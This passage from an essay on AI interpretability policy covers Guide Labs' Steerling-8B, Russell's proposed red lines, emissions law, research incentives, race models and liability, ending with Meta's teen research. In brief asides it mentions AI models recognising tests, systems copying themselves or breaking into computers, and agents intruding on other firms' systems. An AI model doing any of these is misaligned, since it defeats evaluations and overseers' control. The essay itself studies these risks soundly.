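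*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial share of the surviving parameters make sense individually, which is not true of ordinary models. That makes sparse models better to study but no cheaper to use. More practically, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart to an ordinary model on one important subject, such as deception.

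The start-up Guide Labs reports a much lower cost for a looser kind of readability. In February 2026, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a language model of about eight billion parameters that can link what it writes to human-readable concepts, to parts of the prompt and to its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain the design. Just before the model chooses its next words, an extra layer splits its internal activity into more than 33,000 concepts named in advance, further concepts that the model learned without names, and a remainder. The score for each possible word is then a simple sum:

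score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

This sum is exact, whereas circuit tracing relies on an approximate copy of the model. However, some of the concepts in the sum have no names. Suppose Steerling screened the loan and gave "deny" a score of 6.0, with 2.7 coming from named concepts such as consumer debt, 2.7 from unnamed ones and 0.6 from the remainder. Guide Labs counts both kinds when it measures how much of an output its concepts account for, so its figure here would be 5.4 out of 6.0, or 90%. It reports 89% for the finished model. The bank, however, could name the concepts behind only 45% of the score in this example.

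The sum also describes only the last step. An ordinary many-layered network first calculates how strongly each concept is present, so the bank might learn that "consumer debt" raised the score without learning whether the applicant's address helped activate that concept. The link to training data is even weaker, because the system finds passages similar to the output, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused it.

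To measure how much the extra layer hurts performance, they trained small models with and without it, using amounts of computing power that varied a thousandfold. They found a small penalty that did not grow with model size. The layer made up about 89% of the parameters in a ten-million-parameter model, but only 4% of Steerling's, and it would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's. Based on the small models, they forecast that Steerling's error in predicting text would be 2.61, slightly lower than the actual 2.72.

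Comparisons with other companies' models are harder to interpret. The basic version of Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on six tests, about 26% below the mean of five other models, which ranged from 27.9% to 55.4%. Some of the gap is probably due to Steerling's smaller amount of computing and simpler final training, but nobody can tell from these figures how much is due to its readable design.

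No one has tried Steerling's design on a frontier model. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 1,300 times the computing that went into Steerling. Reading a model's concepts also may not be enough to repair it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling and a conventional model, and reports that mechanistic methods could not correct the models' errors even though their internal representations were nearly perfect.

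Nobody has built a readable model as capable as the leading general-purpose ones, so the developers of those models did not pass one up. Their inability to explain their models is not self-inflicted in the way the bank's is. It is still fair to ask whether they looked for an alternative, since a large developer can easily afford to build a model of Steerling's size. If Guide Labs' results hold at larger sizes, developers will also find it harder to claim that they had no choice.

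### Declining to release

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, argues that a developer can always choose not to release a model. He has proposed "red lines" that no system may cross, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers, and he wants developers to show before release that their systems will stay within them. If a developer doesn't understand its system well enough to show this, that is a good reason to keep the system off the market. Similarly, a drug company could not sell an untested pill on the grounds that trials are too difficult.

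Russell's point is a strong reply to the argument from inability, because any company can meet a duty to explain its model or not sell it by choosing not to sell. But the point does not establish that companies have such a duty. The argument from risk supports that duty for particular capabilities that a developer can neither test nor contain. It is much less convincing for something like the retinal model, where trials show that an opaque system would save people's sight.

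Russell's red lines also concern what a system does, not whether anybody can explain it. A developer could prevent a model from copying itself by running it on computers with no outside connection, without learning how the model works. This kind of isolation is not possible for an agent that customers connect to the internet. For such an agent, interpretability might eventually supply evidence that tests cannot.

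Developers sometimes add that if they held a model back, a rival would release something similar. They may be right that one company's restraint would achieve little, but that is an argument for a law that binds all developers.

### A law that asked for the impossible

In 1970 the US Congress set emissions limits for cars that carmakers said they did not have the technology to meet. The Clean Air Act required 1975 models to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models, and 1976 models to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the work on the bill, accepted that it might ask industry to do what then seemed impossible, and Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that it could stop car production. There was some reason to doubt the carmakers, because in 1969 the Justice Department had accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, in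 a case they settled without admitting guilt.

By 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution in exhaust gas into less harmful substances. But the deadlines for meeting the emission limits slipped by years. The Environmental Protection Agency granted a one-year delay in 1973, and further delays followed. The original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect only in 1980 and 1981. Congress weakened the limit for nitrogen oxides in 1977, and the original figure did not return until the 1990s.

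The Act is a useful precedent because it addressed companies that could not yet comply. A carmaker could ask for a one-year extension, but the agency was allowed to grant one only if the technology was unavailable and the company had made a good-faith effort to meet the standard. A company that received the extension still had to meet the standard afterward.

The comparison fails because explanations can't be measured the way emissions can. An inspector can put a car on a test bench and measure the grams of carbon monoxide it emits per mile. Explanation has no equivalent unit, and two reasonable tests can disagree about the same reason, as the example of debts and job history showed. Even a precise limit can tempt companies to cheat. Volkswagen later sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. AI models can sometimes recognise tests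 without being programmed to.

Carmakers also had a promising device to improve, the catalytic converter, which engineers had been working on since the 1950s. The main problems were making it durable and affordable, and removing lead from petrol, because lead ruined the converters. AI researchers have no method that could fully explain a frontier model if only it were cheaper.

The Act limited exhaust emissions and let companies decide how to meet the limits. It never required anyone to explain what happens inside an engine. A closer equivalent for AI would limit wrongful refusals or dangerous actions, and a developer could use interpretability, filters or a simpler model to stay within the limits.

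### What a law could ask for

In 2025 Amodei opposed compulsory interpretability scans of models, "at least at this stage", because it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred disclosure rules, which would let companies learn from one another and let the public see which of them behaved more responsibly. He also supported restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He thought that if democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to get interpretability working before they built the most powerful systems.

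His caution about methods was sensible. A law written in 2024 might well have required developers to use sparse autoencoders, which then looked like the most promising tool. Within a year, Google DeepMind found that simple probes were better at detecting harmful requests. Such a law would have forced companies to keep using the weaker method until the legislature changed it.

The objection is weaker against a rule that specifies a result or a comparison. Rudin suggests that any organisation introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Complying would require no scientific breakthrough, but our bank would have to build at least one scorecard before it used a language model to refuse people. She concedes that her stricter rule, a ban on opaque models wherever an interpretable one performs as well, could discourage companies from doing useful work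 if applied too broadly.

Legislators could also set a standard for the explanations that applicants receive. Suppose a law required banks to state in every refusal letter what would have changed the decision. An inspector could take 1,000 refused applications, make the changes described in the letters and run the applications through the model again. If the model approved 940 of them, the letters would be right 94% of the time, and the bank would fail a 95% standard. Like a measurement in grams per mile, the result would not depend on a theory of neural networks. Applicants would learn whether they can rely on the advice in their letters, though not how the model works or whether the bank's policy is fair.

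A similar standard for developers would be harder to write. Regulators could plant flaws in a copy of a model and require the developer to find a set share of them, but they would first have to decide which flaws matter and how well to hide them. For now, Amodei's objection seems right about a compulsory scan of the whole model and wrong about these more limited rules.

### What waiting would cost

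A rule that kept useful models off the market could do harm even if developers knew how to comply. Barez and colleagues warn in their survey that delaying release for lack of mechanistic understanding could postpone public benefits and would reduce the feedback from real use that helps safety researchers. They report an argument that partial understanding, together with strong safeguards on behaviour, may already be enough for general AI services. They would usually let developers release models that meet well-defined practical thresholds, except in special cases such as high-stakes domains.

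This is a convincing case against demanding full understanding, but most of the replies to the argument from inability do not depend on that demand. A developer can keep investigating a model after releasing it, and a bank can build a scorecard for comparison without waiting for a theory of neural networks. A home loan is probably also among the high-stakes exceptions, because EU law treats credit scoring as high-risk.

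The survey's other concern is that interpretability could take money and people away from safeguards that would protect the public sooner, such as safety training. Its example is the replacement models that researchers use for circuit tracing. Training one for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the authors consider the method unworkable for frontier models, which are far larger. At a few dollars an hour, training the replacement for the smaller model would cost a large developer very little. Cost is a serious objection only for the largest models, whose failures could also do the most damage.

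Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone planning to invest heavily in mechanistic interpretability first estimate how much safety the same money would buy elsewhere. Nobody can yet make that estimate with much confidence. Filters and safety training have more immediate benefits, but Barez and colleagues also expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. The comparison is also based on the assumption that interpretability and other safeguards must share a fixed budget. A developer could instead take the money from the training of its next model, so that its interpretability and filter teams would not have to compete for funding.

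## What under-investment means, and why a market might produce it

Critics who accuse developers of under-investing in interpretability research have to say how much would be enough. They can't just point out that a large developer could afford more, because that is nearly always true. Economists usually say that a project is worth doing if its total benefit to everybody exceeds its cost, and that a developer under-invests when it turns such projects down.

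### Why a small budget proves little

A developer under-invests in interpretability when spending more on it would bring benefits, to the developer or anyone else, worth more than the extra spending. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on research, including $10 million on interpretability. If the methods are immature and another $10 million would bring only $4 million of benefit, the developer is right to stop there. If another $10 million would bring $30 million of benefit, the developer is under-investing, and that would be true even if it already spent $300 million.

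The figures critics often cite don't answer this question. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to be prioritized more or much more, and presents this as a sign of systemic under-investment. The survey is better evidence, because the experts were at least judging whether more work would be worthwhile. But the question covered safety research in general, and the experts weren't asked what they would give up to fund it.

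The answer also depends on whose benefits count. A company can under-invest even by the standard of its own long-term profit, for example if its managers expect to leave within a few years and have to please investors every quarter. A broader benchmark is the industry's combined profit, and a still broader one adds the gains to customers. The broadest also counts the effects on people who never bought anything from the developer, such as the woman whose loan application the bank rejected. Critics who say developers owe the public more research have to use this last benchmark.

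### A project that nobody funds

A hypothetical developer could spend $60 million to build a tool that shows which facts in a long file a model relied on. The tool would be worth $40 million to the developer, whose engineers could find faults faster, and $30 million to rivals, who would read about the method and use it on their own models. It would be worth another $50 million to the public, including loan applicants who would learn the true reasons they were refused.

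The total benefit is $120 million, twice the cost, so the project is worth doing. But the developer would lose $20 million on it, so it turns the project down. The developer's $40 million benefit already includes everything it expects to gain in later years, so its managers could make this decision without being careless or short-sighted.

The project would also be profitable for the industry as a whole, since it is worth $70 million to the developer and its rivals together. They could share the cost, but each would be better off if the others paid. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests one way to address this. The law would require AI companies to insure against catastrophes, and their jointly owned insurer would fund safety research for all of them.

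Either of two changes would make the developer go ahead alone. It could turn the tool into a paid auditing service for banks, capturing $25 million of the value that others would have received for free. The developer's share of the benefit would rise to $65 million, while the total would stay at $120 million. Alternatively, a government could contribute $25 million to the cost, though anything over $20 million would be enough. Taxpayers would then be paying for something worth $50 million to the public. But if the developer was going to launch the auditing service anyway, the government's money would achieve nothing.

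| | Value to the developer ($m) | Cost to the developer ($m) | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project on its own | 40 | 60 | Turns it down |
| With a paid service that captures 25 more | 65 | 60 | Goes ahead |
| With a subsidy of 25 | 40 | 35 | Goes ahead |
| With the paid service, but a delayed release that costs 15 | 65 | 75 | Turns it down |

In the last row, the project takes engineers away from the developer's next model, and the late release costs the developer $15 million in profit. The developer therefore turns the project down, and the same delay would also outweigh the subsidy. If the lost customers buy from a rival, most of the $15 million goes to the rival, so the project is still worth nearly as much to everyone combined as it was without the delay.

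Figures like these are not available for real projects. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the research, says that economic theory predicts under-investment in safety measures but that empirical evidence is scarce. The case therefore depends heavily on whether the reasons for expecting under-investment apply to interpretability.

### Harm to people outside the sale

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When a developer sells a model to a bank, a mortgage applicant has no part in the sale. If an error by the model leads the bank to wrongly refuse her, she loses the home she hoped to buy. The bank loses a good customer without ever finding out, and the developer probably loses nothing.

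Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second edition of the same international report that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A wrongful refusal can be all three, since it is one letter among thousands, its effects may last for decades, and the applicant can't see what caused it. Interpretability could make such harm easier to trace, which is valuable to the applicant but not obviously to the developer, especially if the findings could be used against the developer in court.

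Some externalities fall on other AI companies. If one developer's model caused a disaster comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the public might turn against the whole industry, and the careless developer would bear only part of the damage to the industry's reputation. A company's own reputation gives it some reason to be careful, as the 2025 report notes, but this incentive works best when customers can tell whose product is safer. It is much easier for them to compare how often two chatbots make things up than how likely each is to cause a rare disaster.

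### Results that rivals can copy

A spillover is the part of a research result's value that goes to rivals and others who did not pay for it. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that companies invest less in new ideas than society would prefer, because others can copy those ideas. *Position* (2025) applies his argument to AI developers and includes interpretability tools in the knowledge that could spread.

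Interpretability seems particularly exposed to this problem. A rival can use the method that found the features in another company's model, though the list of features itself is of little use to it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that mechanistic interpretability is a young field where much of the work is still basic research. The company that does this research pays the whole cost up front, however many others later use the results.

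A developer could keep its methods secret, which might make the research more profitable. But rivals would then have to repeat the work or do without it, and outsiders would find it harder to check the developer's claims about its own model. In the example, rivals would lose their $30 million gain, and the public would lose some of its $50 million.

*Position* proposes that the law should instead require leading developers to release small "analog" models, each trained to imitate one of their large ones. Outside researchers could then develop tools on the small models, and developers could use those tools on the large ones. The extra training would cost a developer little. The proposal depends on findings transferring from the small model to the large one, and the small model could easily lack an important fault that the large one has.

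### The cost of falling behind

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its model more capable. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to lead the market, but a catastrophe caused by any of the three would ruin them all. Each therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it creates.

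In Gan's main scenario, the three developers take 18 months to go from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. If they all followed the common rule that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. A developer that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

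These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the simulated companies would race at the assumed speed. The explanation for the race also depends on the starting risk. Competition for first place accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule when the starting risk is 75%, but 44% when it is 25%. The danger that each company imposes on the others accounts for the rest.

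Gan also keeps safety research fixed at 5% of computing power, so the model cannot show that developers devote too little to it. It does show why moving engineers or computers from capability work to interpretability could hurt a company that acts alone. Bengio and Clare likewise warn in their report that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals.

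Faster progress in safety might not end such a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can pause, race or choose any speed in between while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. In the model, both firms racing at full speed remains a stable outcome even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can. Other outcomes are possible, but a breakthrough in interpretability would not rule this one out.

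Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. They were playing a simplified game, but a start-up that is losing money and needs to impress investors could easily face the same pressure.

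Publishing research can ease one of these problems and worsen another. In Gan's model, if all three developers immediately published what they learned about making AI systems more capable, none could get ahead and they would all slow to the safer pace. But a company that has to share its results has less reason to fund the research. Developers might avoid this conflict by funding interpretability jointly.

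### A developer and the companies that use its model

Competition can also increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to a language model to several competing deployers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies, not the developer, bear the cost of such accidents through fines or a damaged reputation. The companies make their decisions in this order:

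1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

An agency's cost of serving one customer is

c = a + b / (k + n<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>β</sup>,

where n is the amount of safety data that the developer uses and k is the amount that the agency adds. With perfect training the cost would be a. The value of b sets how much imperfect training costs, and β sets how quickly more data reduces that cost. Because ρ is between 0 and 1, the developer's general-purpose data helps less than the agency's own.

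The developer may under-invest because it pays for training before it bargains over the fee. The training makes the model more valuable to every agency, but the developer recovers only part of that value. Suppose it gets half, the agencies pay a flat subscription and ρ is 0.5. As long as the agencies add some training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer will use only about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's combined profit. The agencies would gain as a group by paying for more, but each negotiates only its own fee.

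The agencies have the opposite problem. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its competitors. Suppose two agencies offer similar but not identical services (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for interchangeable). For every dollar that one agency's training adds to their combined profit, before the cost of the training, that agency gains about $1.33 and the other loses about 33 cents. Each agency therefore does more training than is best for the two together.

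Travellers also benefit, because lower costs lead to lower prices. If their gains count, each of those dollars becomes $1.75 of total benefit, more than the $1.33 that the agency receives. The agency therefore spends too much by the industry's benchmark but too little by the one that includes travellers. With more than seven such agencies, competition would make them spend too much by both benchmarks. Neither counts the direct harm that bad advice does to travellers, which Tsoy considers separately.

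Tsoy also examines minimum standards. If regulators set a standard for the finished chatbots that is stricter than what the agencies already achieve, the agencies have to do more training, and the developer does at least as much as before. If regulators instead set a standard for the developer's model, the agencies respond by doing less. Suppose each agency wants 100 units of useful training in total and the developer supplies 30, so the agency adds 70. If regulators make the developer supply 50, the agency adds only 50 and the chatbot is no safer. The rule may still save money, since the developer does the work once for everybody, but it improves safety only if it requires more than 100 units. A very strict standard of either kind could lead the agencies to stop using AI or drive the developer out of the market.

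The model covers safety training that reduces ordinary errors, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk, so applying it to interpretability is an inference. The part about the developer seems to apply, because a good interpretability tool would help every deployer and the developer would recover only some of its value. The part about the agencies applies poorly, because a bank that cannot see inside a closed model can't make up for the developer's lack of research, however hard it competes with other banks. More safety data also reduces errors fairly predictably in Tsoy's model, whereas an interpretability project may find nothing useful.

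### Research that pays for itself

If interpretability makes products better, developers will fund it without outside pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes this argument about hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Customers hesitate to use an unreliable model for important work, so a company that solved the problem would have a large advantage. More generally, competition should encourage companies to prevent frequent accidents that annoy their customers.

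Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) expect much larger commercial rewards, predicting in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that the companies that make AI understandable will come to dominate the industry. They compare today's closed developers to AOL, which once controlled internet access for millions of people but lost out to companies such as Google that made the web easier to use. One analogy is weak evidence for this prediction, and McGrath co-founded Goodfire, an interpretability company. They also ask the US government for sustained funding because they expect the work to take many more years. If it does, the profits may be too distant, or too likely to go to someone else, to persuade today's developers to pay for it.

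The argument is correct about any project whose commercial value covers its cost, but showing that interpretability has some commercial use doesn't show that it will cover its cost. In the earlier example, a product that brought in another $25 million was enough, but $10 million would have left the developer $10 million short. The argument is least convincing for rare catastrophes, because customers seldom notice when a company prevents something that was unlikely to happen anyway.

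### Public money and government purchasing

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that the US government pay for more of this research. It suggests measures such as grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone creates it. It also recommends that federal agencies work with developers and interpretability researchers to find weaknesses in AI systems used for national security.

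Grants are a good answer to spillovers if the researchers publish their results. Universities can do work that would benefit every developer but that no single developer would pay for. Tax credits are less precise, because companies would also claim them for research they had already planned, and some might relabel ordinary debugging as interpretability. A credit also has to be large enough to change a developer's decision. In the earlier example, a 25% credit would reduce the developer's cost from $60 million to $45 million, which is still more than the $40 million the developer would gain. A 40% credit would reduce the cost to $36 million and make the research worth funding.

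Money is also of limited use to researchers who can't see inside the models. Bau and colleagues complained in 2025 that interpretability research on reasoning models was concentrating on DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to the internal calculations of its own models. They recommend funding the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers run experiments inside a model without copying its parameters. Bau directs that project, so he has an interest in its funding, but the recommendation addresses a real obstacle.

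The federation's other main proposal is that federal agencies should prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work. An agency could treat poor understanding of a system as part of its cost, for instance by adding $2 million to the price of a $10 million opaque system when it compares bids. It would then choose a more interpretable system priced at $11 million. This would give developers a commercial reason to do interpretability research, much as the paid auditing service does in the example.

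The agency would need a way to decide which system was more interpretable, and the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that ranking them is currently difficult. Guide Labs' figure of 89% for Steerling, for instance, includes concepts that nobody has named. An agency that accepted such figures could reward companies for defining interpretability loosely. It would do better to use a criterion it could test, such as whether the reasons a system gives for its decisions correctly predict what would change them.

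### A third of the research budget

In a paper on extreme AI risks, whose final version appeared in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third" of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. This target is simple, but it would require a very large change at any company that now spends a few percent.

They choose the figure based on what is at stake and describe it as comparable to spending on capabilities, but they do not calculate whether the benefits of safety research would justify spending exactly a third. That share might be too much for a company that makes a narrow tool and too little for one whose model could help somebody build a weapon.

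The rule also would not guarantee much interpretability research. Bengio and colleagues list nine research areas, including interpretability, robustness and tests for dangerous capabilities. If a company divided the money equally among them, interpretability would get less than 4% of its research budget, and a company could meet the target without doing any interpretability research.

Auditors would struggle to decide what counts as safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that outsiders can detect whether computers are training a model or serving customers, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. This difficulty would also complicate rules that set a minimum share of computing power for safety research, which the AI Futures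 Project has proposed. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. That pledge was easier to define than most because it named a single research problem.

The call was also voluntary, so a company that moved a third of its budget to safety while its rivals did not might fall behind. A law that bound every developer would remove that disadvantage, but the companies could still race with the rest of their budgets. In Gan's model of the race, requiring all three developers to devote 25% of their computing power to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while the common rule on speed lowers it to 4%.

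Even a binding rule would measure how much a company spends on safety rather than how much it learns. A developer could spend a third of its budget on safety and still miss a flaw that somebody had planted in its model.

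## Liability, and whether a company is safer not knowing

If a developer studies its model and finds a flaw, its record of the finding can later help someone sue it. Some critics therefore suspect developers of strategic ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something because knowing it would hurt them. The behavior of companies in other industries gives critics some reason to suspect this. But ignorance protects a company only under certain legal rules, or when the people the company harms would struggle to prove their case without its research.

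### How a finding becomes evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, including internal emails, test results and slides. Suppose the developer of our bank's loan model builds a probe and finds that the model represents the ethnic make-up of an applicant's neighbourhood. An engineer writes a memo recommending further work, but the developer releases the model anyway.

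If refused applicants later sue the developer, their lawyers could use the memo to show that the harm was foreseeable. This matters because a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a risk it knew or should have known about. The memo could also persuade a jury to award punitive damages, which many states allow when a company knowingly ignores a danger. Without the memo, the applicants would have to rely on refusal rates and expert witnesses. A jury might also misread such a document, for instance by taking a feature labelled "deception" as proof that the model lies.

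A company that sells a screening tool can be the defendant in such a case. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software had screened his applications, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

Automatic monitoring creates evidence too. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own software had flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm content. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. A company without such software would have had no flags to explain, but it would also have been less likely to notice that he needed help.

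Companies can keep some documents confidential. American law protects communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and it gives similar protection to material a company prepares for a lawsuit. The protection doesn't cover the underlying facts, and a company can't get it for ordinary research just by sending a lawyer a copy.

### One flaw under three rules

A hypothetical developer can pay $1 million for a study that will show whether its model has a particular flaw. There is a 10% chance that the model has the flaw, which would cause $50 million of harm. Fixing it would cost $3 million, but the developer can't fix a flaw it hasn't found.

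If nobody does the study, the expected harm is 10% of $50 million, or $5 million. If the developer does the study and fixes any flaw it finds, the expected cost is $1 million plus 10% of $3 million, or $1.3 million. The study is worth doing, but the developer's decision depends on what the law makes it pay for.

| The developer is liable for | Its expected cost without the study ($m) | Its expected cost with the study and any repair ($m) | Its decision |
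|---|---|---|---|
| All harm from the flaw | 5 | 1.3 | Does the study |
| Harm from the flaw only if it knew | 0 | 1.3 | Avoids the study |
| Harm from the flaw if it failed to investigate | 5 | 1.3 | Does the study |

Only the rule about known flaws gives the developer a financial reason to skip the study. Skipping it saves the developer $1.3 million and leaves other people to bear the expected $5 million of harm. The developer's worst choice under that rule would be to do the study and ignore the result, because it would then expect to pay $6 million.

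Under strict liability, a company is liable for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that this rule leads companies to learn as much about their risks as is best for society. For negligence, he found that the result depends on the details of the rule, as Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarise in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. Some versions consider only how much care a company took, while others also consider whether it should have found out more.

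Interpretability research is less reliable than the study in the example. Suppose the study would detect the flaw only one time in ten. Including the harm from flaws it missed, the expected cost of doing it would be about $5.5 million, compared with $5 million for not doing it. Skipping the study would be better, and a strictly liable developer would skip it. But if the law excused any developer that had investigated, the developer would do the study anyway, because spending about $1 million would protect it from an expected $5 million in damages. Bajtelsmit and Thistle mention an argument by Louis Kaplow and Shavell that a negligence rule can encourage too much investigation for a similar reason. A court that wanted to avoid rewarding useless studies would have to ask whether the study had a reasonable chance of finding anything.

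Insurance can also weaken a company's incentive to investigate its product's dangers, even under strict liability. As Bajtelsmit and Thistle explain, a company that doesn't know how dangerous its product is can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates, it may learn that its product is more dangerous than average and have to pay more. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers don't charge for most of the risk from AI agents, which falls under existing policies such as those for cyberattacks and general liability. A company with such a policy would probably save nothing on its premium by learning more about its agents.

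### When companies must publish what they find

Requiring companies to publish their findings can stop them from hiding bad news, but it can also discourage them from looking for it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares the two effects in a model where companies choose whether to investigate their products.

Suppose a test is equally likely to show a product is safe or risky. The company earns $10 million if buyers learn the product is safe and $2 million if they learn it is risky.

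- If the law requires disclosure, buyers know that a silent company hasn't tested its product. They assume an average risk, and the company earns $5 million. Testing would raise its expected profit to $6 million, so it would pay up to $1 million for the test.
- If disclosure is voluntary, the company can hide a bad result. Buyers are a little suspicious of silence, so a silent company earns $4 million. Testing gives it an equal chance of earning $10 million or $4 million, which averages $7 million, so it would pay up to $3 million for the test.

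The company would therefore run a $2 million test only under voluntary disclosure. Buyers would then hear good news half the time, whereas under the mandatory rule they would learn nothing. With a cheaper test, the mandatory rule would be better, because the company would test under either rule and buyers would hear the bad news too. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society when companies are not liable for harm or are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability the rules have the same effect, because customers know they will receive compensation and so don't need to worry about the risk.

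Their model covers harm to a company's own customers, but a refused loan applicant is not the developer's customer, and the bank may care less about her losses than she does. The basic problem probably still applies to AI, since a developer that had to publish every internal finding would have less reason to look for embarrassing ones.

Polinsky and Shavell note that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate how much companies investigate, but real testing rules have gaps. American mattress makers, for instance, had to test whether a mattress resisted a flame but not whether its smoke was toxic. Even so, a law that required a developer to run specified tests and publish the results would make it harder to avoid discovering problems than a law that only required the developer to publish what it knew.

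### Chemicals that nobody tested

Strict liability encourages research only if victims can prove what harmed them. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argues that victims of toxic products often can't. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce scientific evidence that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but it has little reason to supply evidence for a lawsuit against itself.

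In the earlier example, suppose victims could prove their case only one time in five unless the developer had done the study. Under strict liability, the expected cost of skipping the study would fall from $5 million to $1 million, less than the $1.3 million cost of the study and repair. The developer would then skip the study, even though the law made it liable for all the harm.

Wagner cites a 1984 National Research Council review that found no toxicity information for about 80% of some 48,500 unregulated chemicals on the market. Reviewers could make at least a partial health assessment for more than 90% of pesticides and drugs, which companies generally had to test before selling, but for only about 10% of the unregulated chemicals.

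These figures are good evidence that companies test more when the law requires it, but weaker evidence that the fear of lawsuits stopped them from testing the other chemicals. Many companies might have skipped the research anyway, because a cancer study cost $2–4 million in the 1990s and customers rarely preferred a tested product to an untested one. Wagner herself blames liability law only in part.

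She also separates questions that science cannot answer from those that nobody has paid to answer, and criticises courts for making victims bear the consequences when either kind goes unanswered. The same distinction applies to AI. Nobody can list every reason for a model's decision on a long loan file, but anyone with the model can rerun the file with a different address to see whether the decision changes.

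Someone refused a loan by an AI model, like someone exposed to a chemical, may never learn what caused the harm. But when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim usually notices, and both companies may have logs. Not knowing how its model works therefore protects a developer best against liability for small harms to many scattered people, and much less for a conspicuous accident.

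### Meta's research on teenagers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research, including a slide saying Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The leak helped set off investigations and lawsuits against the company, now called Meta.

Some of the plaintiffs accuse Meta of abandoning research when it didn't like the results. According to a court filing that became public in November 2025, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then cancelled further work and dismissed the findings as a product of negative media coverage, although some of its own researchers thought they were valid. One employee allegedly compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies' silence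 about cigarettes. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C. found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. She ruled that Meta could not use attorney–client privilege to withhold the relevant documents, because privilege doesn't protect advice that helps a client commit a crime or fraud. Meta described the conversations as routine legal advice and denied that anyone had deleted research findings.

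Current and former Meta employees told Congress in 2025 that company lawyers began screening research on children's safety in virtual reality after Haugen's leak. They said the lawyers suggested that researchers either describe findings more vaguely or involve lawyers in sensitive projects so that attorney-client privilege would cover the work. Meta disputes their account.

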